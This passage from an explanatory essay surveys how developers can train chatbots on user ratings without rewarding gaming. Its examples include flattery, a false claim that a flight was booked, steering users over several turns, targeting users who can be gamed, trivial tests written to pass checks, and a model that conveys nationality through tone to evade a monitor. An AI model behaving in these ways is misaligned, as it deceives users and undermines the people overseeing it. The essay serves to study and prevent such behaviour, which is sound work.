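The same log, with an average of five replies, may mean that the user gets a benefit of 10 or a benefit of 1. If the developer keeps making the chat more compulsive, conversations get longer until the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the impulse to continue changes, the user gets no net benefit at the point of highest engagement. Engagement can also mislead when the user isn't impulsive, for example when an assistant spreads a one-message answer over six messages.

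They suggest using surveys to check what engagement means in a particular product. A company could ask people how long they had wanted to spend and compare this with how long they stayed. In the third row of the table, the difference is three replies. The company could also interrupt the session with a reminder to take a break. Someone with a reason to continue will carry on, while someone continuing on impulse may leave. OpenAI added such reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, so it could show them at random and compare how many people leave with and without them. Some people may leave out of irritation, so the results would need careful interpretation.

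A user who gives a heart during a pleasant chat is making a choice in the moment. Asking her the next day is more likely to show what she thinks on reflection. But if a company treats her reflective preferences as her real ones, it has already decided which of her preferences count.

### Separate questions

It can help to ask users separately whether a reply was interesting, useful or correct, because one rating can change without the others. In the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, people grew tired of the warm chatbots as company, but their judgements of the chatbots' usefulness stayed steady.

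*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs of past conversations to estimate what would happen if a health coach always used its tools instead of never using them. In two of four user groups, the objective score rose while satisfaction fell, a conflict that a single combined score would have hidden. Both measures rose in the third group and fell in the fourth. These estimates are less reliable than results from an experiment.

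The developer also has to keep the scores separate during training. If one reply scores 0.9 for interest and 0.4 for usefulness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7, adding them favours the first reply by 1.3 to 1.2. A safer rule would count interest only for replies that meet a minimum usefulness score.

Separate questions don't help a user judge what she can't see, and sycophancy can distort her answers, as it did in the political experiments. It may work better to ask a factual question, such as "Did the landlord return your deposit?", once she can answer it.

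Users could also compare two replies after they have had time to think. Comparison alone isn't enough, since ChatGPT was already collecting millions of choices between replies when it became sycophantic. But a later comparison would let users reconsider a flattering reply next to a candid one, and would show how they would have rated the alternative, which thumbs ratings don't. They would need help remembering the conversation, and participants in the BITE study found that the original prompts and their browsing history helped them reconstruct what they had been thinking. One participant also said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how affirming the chatbot was. That awareness may improve her ratings, but they would then no longer represent users who hadn't taken part in such a study.

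### Someone else as the judge

Outside raters, like paid annotators, remove much of the reward for flattering or targeting the user.

Different kinds of outside raters solve different problems. A representative panel corrects for most users never rating anything, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. Experts can notice mistakes that a panel would miss. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write criteria for judging complex conversations. Someone outside a quarrel can also consider the absent sister's side, as Reddit's commenters did.

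But an outsider doesn't know what the user wanted. Jin and colleagues examined the preferences of 5,000 people in WildChat. About 50 per cent clearly preferred full, informative answers and 36 per cent concise ones, so a panel's majority vote would suit many users badly. Some people's preferences also varied by subject. For example, they preferred step-by-step explanations in mathematics but quick conclusions in everyday advice.

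There is also a moral objection. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs can disempower them, even if it is meant to help. A panel that decides how much comfort a grieving man should get can disempower him in the same way.

Raters with no personal stake in a conversation can also miss hidden faults. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, such evaluators approved many wrong answers. To catch these faults, an outside rater needs evidence the user lacks, such as the tool's output or the other side of the story, and enough time to examine it. Outside review also means showing a private conversation to a stranger. Most participants in the BITE study were comfortable with the consent procedure, but three of the eight wanted finer control over what they shared.

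### Correcting for known biases

If a developer knows how raters err, it can try to correct the ratings afterwards. Suppose a rating equals usefulness plus $b\,x$, where $x$ is something irrelevant, such as the delay before a reply. The developer estimates $b$ and subtracts $b\,x$. In the health-coaching logs, replies that took less than 10 seconds had an average rating of 4.25, and those that took more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98. Removing this difference would be right if delay were its only cause. But slow replies may also be worse on average because they answer harder questions, and then the correction would make them look too good.

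The size of a bias can also vary. *MemUse* (2026) analysed 1,270 rated sessions with 29 users and found that an increase of one standard deviation in reply length went with a rise of 0.179 standard deviations in satisfaction. That figure fell to about 0.11 when users referred back to earlier conversations one standard deviation more than usual, and rose to about 0.25 when they did so one standard deviation less than usual. A flat correction of 0.179 would therefore penalise long replies too much in the first case and too little in the second. It would also penalise longer answers that deserve their higher ratings.

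Training magnifies any error left after the ratings are corrected for bias. Suppose a flattering reply and a candid one are equally useful, but raters give the flattering one 0.4 points too many. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, training on the raw ratings multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by about 55. If the developer subtracts only 0.2 points to correct for the bias, the odds still rise by a factor of 7.4. If she subtracts 0.6, they fall by the same factor, and the model becomes less likely to give even deserved praise. The correction needed may also change once the model learns a subtler form of flattery that the estimate doesn't cover.

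*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests labelling doubtful feedback instead of correcting it. Each training example includes a description of how trustworthy its feedback is. Once the model is in use, the developer tells it that a highly reliable monitor is watching. The developer doesn't need to know the exact size of a bias, but still has to know which ratings to distrust. The method also relies on the model adapting to the evaluator it thinks is watching, which could cause trouble if the model came to doubt that the monitor was there.

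### The failed booking, rated three ways

Suppose the traveller with the 35-minute connection can get one of three replies after the booking tool fails. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 10.

| Reply | Traveller, at once | Traveller, next day | Outsider with the tool's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the failure and offers another flight | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Says the flight is booked | 9 | 1 if he has found out, otherwise 9 | 1 |
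| Asks whether he really wants such a tight connection, without mentioning the failure | 6 | 6 | 2 if the outsider notices the omission, otherwise 6 |

If travellers rate the reply immediately, the lie gets a higher rating than the honest reply. If they rate it the next day, and a share $d$ of them has discovered the lie, its average rating is $9-8d$. That is still higher than the honest reply's 7 whenever $d$ is below 25 per cent. People who fly in six weeks may well not have checked by then.

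BITE would not catch this lie, because it waits for a related email before asking the user, and a booking that doesn't exist produces no confirmation email. The company would have to ask everyone at a fixed time instead. "Have you received your ticket?" would work better than "How did we do?" because it prompts the traveller to look. Simulated hindsight could fail similarly. A world model given only the assistant's claim that the flight was booked would predict a pleasant flight, so it also needs the tool's error message as input.

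An outsider who sees only the conversation is as easy to fool as the traveller. If she also has the tool's log, she can spot the lie immediately, and so could a simple program that compares the assistant's claim with the error message. The evasive question about the connection is harder to judge, and the automated filter in the original booking experiment let similar replies through. The question may even be good advice, since 35 minutes is short for a huge airport. She can see from the log that the assistant left out the failure, but only the traveller can say whether he was glad of the warning.

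## Can a model be trained safely on imperfect ratings?

An outsider with the tool's log can spot a false claim that a booking was made, but no company can check every conversation this way. Most ratings will come from users who see only the reply, so developers need ways to train on ratings that are sometimes wrong. They can limit how far the ratings change the model, stop rewarding it for changing the user, add another judge, or check whether the trained model games the ratings.

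### Limiting the pressure

The simplest way to limit the influence of ratings is to give them a small weight alongside other rewards, as in Meta's heart experiment. Suppose the main reward puts a candid reply 0.2 points ahead of a flattering one, while ratings from a user who can be gamed put the flattering reply 0.7 points ahead. With a weight of 0.1, the ratings add 0.07 to the flattering reply's score and the candid reply stays ahead, but with a weight of 0.3 they add 0.21, which is enough to put the flattering reply ahead. The small weight works here only because the main reward is higher for the candid reply. If the main reward scores the two replies equally, any weight on the ratings favours the flattering one, and with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, even a weight of 0.1 doubles its odds.

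A stronger KL penalty reduces the effect of every error in the ratings. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out by how much. Let $r^*$ be the reward the developer really wants, $\tilde r$ the reward learned from ratings, and $\mathcal N=\tilde r-r^*$ the error. Compared with the best policy for $r^*$, the best policy for $\tilde r$ multiplies each reply's probability by

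$$e^{\mathcal N(x,y)/\beta}$$

and then rescales. The researchers, who work at Apple, conclude that the loss of true reward grows exponentially with the error and with $1/\beta$. This is true of the factor, but the loss itself levels off, because it can't exceed the difference between the best and worst replies.

Suppose a candid reply has a usefulness of 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, but the learned reward scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.9. The reference model gives each reply half the time, so its average usefulness is 0.65.

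| KL penalty $\beta$ | Average usefulness if trained on usefulness | Average usefulness if trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

No penalty makes these ratings helpful. A strong penalty keeps the damage small, but it also prevents the model from learning most of what it could from accurate ratings on other questions.

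*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail altogether if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. For example, the reference model might give a nonsensical reply once in a trillion times, and the reward model might overrate that reply by 1,000 points. A policy that gave it one time in a hundred would gain 10 points of average reward without being more useful, yet its KL divergence from the reference model would be only about 0.22. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of such extreme errors in the reward models they tested, but they warn that future models might make them.

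Stopping training early has much the same effect as a KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) scored models with both the reward model used in training and a "gold" reward model that stood in for people's true preferences. Changing the penalty changed when the gold score levelled off, but not the gold score a model reached at a given distance from its starting point.

The developer still has to know when to stop training, and she can't judge this from ratings if they keep rising. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, suggest watching for unusual replies. Their reward model compresses each reply into a representation that keeps what predicts people's preferences and discards the rest. They measure how far each new reply lies from the replies the model gave before reinforcement learning, and flag it if less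 than 1 per cent of those earlier replies would be expected to lie as far out. A rising share of flagged replies is a signal to stop. Across four language models and 15 datasets, replies that gamed the reward lay far from the earlier ones. But the researchers used GPT-4 to decide which replies were gaming the reward, so the test may miss whatever GPT-4 misses. The method may also miss compliments that the model often gave before reinforcement learning, because they may not look unusual.

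Developers can also average the scores of several reward models. If the models' errors are independent, the error in the average score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ models. Suppose each of 16 reward models overrates flattery by 0.4 points, plus a random error of typically 0.2. Averaging cuts the random part to 0.05 but leaves the 0.4 unchanged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that enlarging the ensemble leads to the policy that maximises the models' average reward, including any bias they share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real cases of it.

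Using several language models as evaluators doesn't solve this either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems from the judgements of an ensemble of evaluators. Its accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the reward from the ensemble kept rising.

Ratings can also be useful without serving as a reward. Meta's character team came to use predicted thumbs ratings only to help select training examples. A developer could go further and use ratings only to choose which conversations experts review and label. The model would then not be trained directly on a thumbs-up from a user it had deceived. But if only low ratings triggered a review, experts would not see the lies that users rated highly.

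Alternatively, developers could use ratings only to block bad releases. Each yes-or-no decision gives the model at most one bit of information from the ratings, so gaming would take many releases to develop. But if an update makes a flattering model more candid and approval falls from 70 to 67 per cent, a rule against any fall in approval would keep the flattering version. A fixed minimum of, say, 60 per cent would allow the update and still block a version that users found useless.

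### Removing the reward for changing the user

None of these limits changes what the ratings reward. If users rate flattery above candour, a weaker signal only makes the model learn flattery more slowly or less completely. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing the objective itself, so that a system gains nothing by influencing what they call "delicate" things, such as a user's tastes and political beliefs. These are delicate because it is hard to say what they should be and easy for a system to change them for the worse.

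In simplified form, training then maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[R(S_a,\,Z_{\bar a})\big].$$

Here $S_a$ is everything the system may freely affect, such as whether a booking exists, after it gives reply $a$. $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part as it would have been after a default reply $\bar a$. Suppose the Spanish learner whose chatbot drifted towards vocabulary games rates the games 5 out of 10 at first but 8 after a month of them, and rates conversation practice 6 throughout. Ordinary long-term training favours the games because it counts the later 8s. If the default is that her tastes stay as they were, the path-specific objective scores the games at 5 and favours conversation practice.

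The system can still respond to changes that happen for other reasons. In a small example from the paper, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path by a river. Pushing the person in would earn a reward of 10, while taking the long path earns 1. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, but it will take the short one if the person is already in the water.

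To use the method, a developer must estimate how the user would have changed after the default replies. She can simulate the user with a trusted older chatbot, assume a rule for how tastes drift, or treat the user's initial tastes as fixed. Experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so the estimate also depends on assumptions about how people change.

The researchers tried all three versions in the news-recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues. Each slowed the drift in readers' tastes without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. None stopped the drift, because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their tastes. The method removes the reward for influencing people but allows influence as a side effect, so it is safe only if that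 side effect is harmless. It may be harmless to the political views of someone who hears many opinions, but is less likely to be harmless to an isolated user with a growing delusion.

Ratings in chat are also hard to use because a compliment from the model can lift the user's mood before she gives her rating. The training objective requires the rating she would have given if the compliment hadn't affected her mood, which she can't supply. A frozen reward model can provide ratings instead, but if it was trained on flattered users' ratings, it will still reward flattery.

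Carroll and colleagues, in their 2022 work on recommender systems, keep the ordinary reward and add terms that make harmful shifts in taste less profitable. Their system maximises the average of

$$\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\hat r(u_t^{\text{nat}}),$$

where $\hat r(u)$ is how much a person with tastes $u$ would value the chosen item. The tastes are those she has now ($u_t$), those she started with ($u_0$), and those she would have developed with random recommendations ($u_t^{\text{nat}}$). The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two count. A system that converts people to something they used to dislike does well on the first term and badly on the others. The table shows results for simulated users when all three terms had equal weight.

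| Training objective | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The gains in the last two columns are unsurprising, because training rewarded them. They came with a loss of engagement, shown in the first column. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but engagement is 30 per cent lower than with ordinary long-term training and about 8 per cent lower than with training on immediate engagement.

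Real tastes are hidden, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what people saw and chose. A recommender trained only against this model still scored well when judged by the simulated users' true tastes. However, the model estimated the combined score of the recommender without the added terms at 7.17, when it was really 3.36, so a developer who relied on the model would have underestimated the harm.

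It is also unclear what the "natural" comparison would be for a chatbot, since random replies would be nonsense. A company could keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older version, but that version influences people too. And the added terms penalise welcome changes. If the Spanish learner came to love the conversation practice she had dreaded, the term for her initial tastes would penalise the chatbot for helping her.

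### Short horizons and foresight

A developer can avoid modelling users' tastes by refusing to credit a reply with rewards that come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action $a$ in state $s$ with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

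$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

the immediate reward plus an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will prove. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests. A chatbot could similarly spend several turns undermining a user's trust in her doctor so that she later rates the chatbot's advice highly. Under MONA, the early turns earn no reward from that rating.

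MONA can't prevent flattery, because flattery is rewarded within a single reply, as the MONA paper states. Nor can it prevent a model from falsely claiming to have made a booking when the claim earns an immediate thumbs-up. Much training on ratings already treats each reply as a separate decision, and models still learn to flatter. MONA also leaves a system with an incentive to win over whoever supplies the approval, so a short horizon offers little protection if that person is the user.

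The overseer must judge from foresight, without seeing the outcome. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries alone. It wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, which perfectly predicted the right decision in this invented data. MONA prevented the model from using nationality as long as approval depended on judging the summary itself. When approval instead depended on the decision a frozen model made from the summary, the summaries began to convey nationality through their tone.

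Farquhar, Varma and colleagues see this as a warning about hindsight ratings, which also reward outcomes. The risk depends largely on whether the chatbot can affect the outcome that the rater sees. Training on simulated hindsight led real shoppers to better purchases, and there the chatbot couldn't change facts such as a television's resolution. Foresight seems safer when the outcome is how satisfied someone says she is with a decision the chatbot talked her into, because the chatbot can influence her answer.

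Good foresight is hard to supply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with a learned predictor in a small game. The agent must push a box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original work used about a million, so it may have learned too little either to cheat or to succeed.

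### Adding another judge

Since a short horizon leaves flattery profitable, a developer may want to penalise it directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* calculates the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree more often with a user's false belief. For a prompt $x$, in the notation used here, it is

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{\mathbb E[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{reply agrees}]}{\mathbb E[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{reply corrects}]}\right\},$$

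with both averages taken over the reference model's replies. If every agreeing reply scores 0.7 and every correction 0.5, the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the advantage exactly. A few agreeing replies with very high scores would call for a larger one. The guarantee is only that agreement won't increase, so a reference model that is already sycophantic stays sycophantic.

Such a penalty would often be needed. When the researchers tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or wrongly disputed a right one, the models scored agreement above correction, on average, for 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The penalty is still theoretical. It needs a judge that can detect whether the user is wrong and whether the reply agrees with them. A policy trained against an imperfect judge may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the judge doesn't detect.

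An AI judge can also reintroduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that might lead a judge to favour it, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote a rubric, or marking guide, that emphasised it. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some rubrics still rewarded agreement. The one for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A paired rubric for each value emphasised its opposite.

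The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the judge's scores, once with each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the value-emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88 per cent of test replies, compared with 36.93 per cent for those trained with the opposite rubrics. The difference grew steadily from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95 after 1,000. It was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

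A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89 per cent, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. The researchers had also chosen values likely to produce the effect, and 20 values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. A rubric that emphasises kindness therefore doesn't always make a model flatter users. But a developer who adds an AI judge to correct users' ratings should test it on pairs of replies in which the kinder reply is wrong.

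### Looking for gaming

A developer can predict some gaming before training. For any measure $g$, such as an expert's score or the rate of inappropriate agreement, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that training on reward $r$ would ideally change its average by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

She generates many replies with the current model, scores each on both $r$ and $g$, and checks whether replies with a high reward do worse on $g$. In the paper's tests, up to a thousand replies per prompt were usually enough, though weak KL penalties required more. If she does this separately for different kinds of user, she may find targeting that doesn't show up in the overall average. The method can't predict tactics that never appear in the current model's replies.

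*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives some evidence that such predictions work. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger groups made sycophancy more common where reward models favoured agreement, and rarer where they favoured correction.

Disagreement between reward models can also reveal gaming, provided that the models learned from people with different information. Models trained on the same travellers' ratings will all give high scores to replies that falsely claim a booking was made, but a model trained on ratings from experts who saw the tool's log would give those replies low scores.

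Grading agreement by whether the user was right helps to monitor sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that first classifies each claim, for example as valid, contested or refuted, then places the reply on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched human judgements on about 92 per cent of nearly 400 examples, which is good enough for comparing two versions of a model but less so for finding individual failures. If 2 per cent of replies were inappropriate and the grader misjudged 8 per cent of both appropriate and inappropriate replies, about four in five of its warnings would be false.

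Profile-swap tests check for targeting by asking the same question under different user profiles. A different verdict suggests targeting unless a fact about the user justifies it, as Ruth's warfarin does. The questions have to suit the profiles. Mismatched profiles hardly changed the models' behaviour in Meta's experiments, so pairing them at random could miss the problem. The tests also need to include users who seem closed to disagreement. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from these users and 14.0 per cent of those from the most open users. A tester would need roughly 600 questions for each version to detect a rise from 22 to 29 per cent reliably, or fewer if she compares the replies in pairs.

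A developer who audits a random sample of the best-rated conversations may find very little gaming. In the earlier example, where the model flattered only the 2 per cent of users who were gameable, 2.6 per cent of all thumbs-up would go to flattery. An auditor who read 100 conversations with a thumbs-up would find two or three cases. Looking for groups of users whose ratings rose unusually fast between versions of the model would work better, if the developer can identify the groups.

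The audit can also help correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* has people compare the behaviour of a policy trained on the flawed reward with that of a trusted reference policy. The method then learns a correction that mainly lowers the scores of overrated behaviour. In tests outside chat, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. For a chatbot, the people making the comparisons would need more information than the users had, or they would repeat the users' mistakes.

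Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward gives the model another proxy to game, so at least one check should stay out of training. In the loan experiment, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model trained in the ordinary way conveyed nationality through tone instead. The monitor missed this concealment but probably didn't cause it, because the model did the same when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty.

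### Which combination covers what

The methods fit together because they fail in different places.

| Route to a better rating | Protection in training | Check afterwards | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Small weight on ratings; penalty for endorsing false claims | Agreement graded by validity | Some deserved support; a grader reads personal conversations |
| Hidden failure | Reward based on the tool's log | Audit with the log | Reviewers see what users did |
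| False certainty | Judge with better information; later outcomes | Compare confidence with what happened | More hedging; follow-up questions |
| Changing tastes | Path-specific objective or added terms for other tastes | Comparison group on an older version | Less engagement; some welcome changes lost; long personal histories |
| Steering over several turns | MONA, with someone other than the user giving approval | Review of whole conversations | Useful plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
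| Choosing when to ask for a rating | Fixed or random timing | Compare ratings with those of a random sample | Some badly timed requests |
| Targeting gameable users | Rating predictor that can't see profiles | Profile swaps; changes in ratings by group | Less personal replies; sorting users by vulnerability |

Hiding the profile from the rating predictor would remove much of the reward for targeting gameable users. In the example where 2 per cent of users are gameable, candid replies get far more thumbs-up overall than flattery. A predictor that can't distinguish between users would score candid replies higher for everyone, even if the chatbot could still read the profile. But a user's message can reveal as much as a profile. The predictor also wouldn't reward the chatbot for warning Ruth about her warfarin, because it couldn't see that she takes it. A separate judge of accuracy could be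 given her medical details but not her ratings.

Protections against a chatbot changing its users' tastes require the most personal information. To estimate how a user's tastes would have developed without the chatbot, a company needs a model of how they respond to what the chatbot shows her, and a manipulative system would need the same model. For an ordinary assistant, it may be wiser not to train on long-term engagement than to collect years of users' history to make such training safer.

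Hidden failures are the easiest to deal with when software can check the facts. A program can compare "your flight is booked" with the booking tool's response without modelling the user, and with almost no loss of helpfulness. False certainty is much harder to prevent, because for many questions about health, law or relationships, no log contains the answer, and an outside judge may be as easily persuaded as the user.
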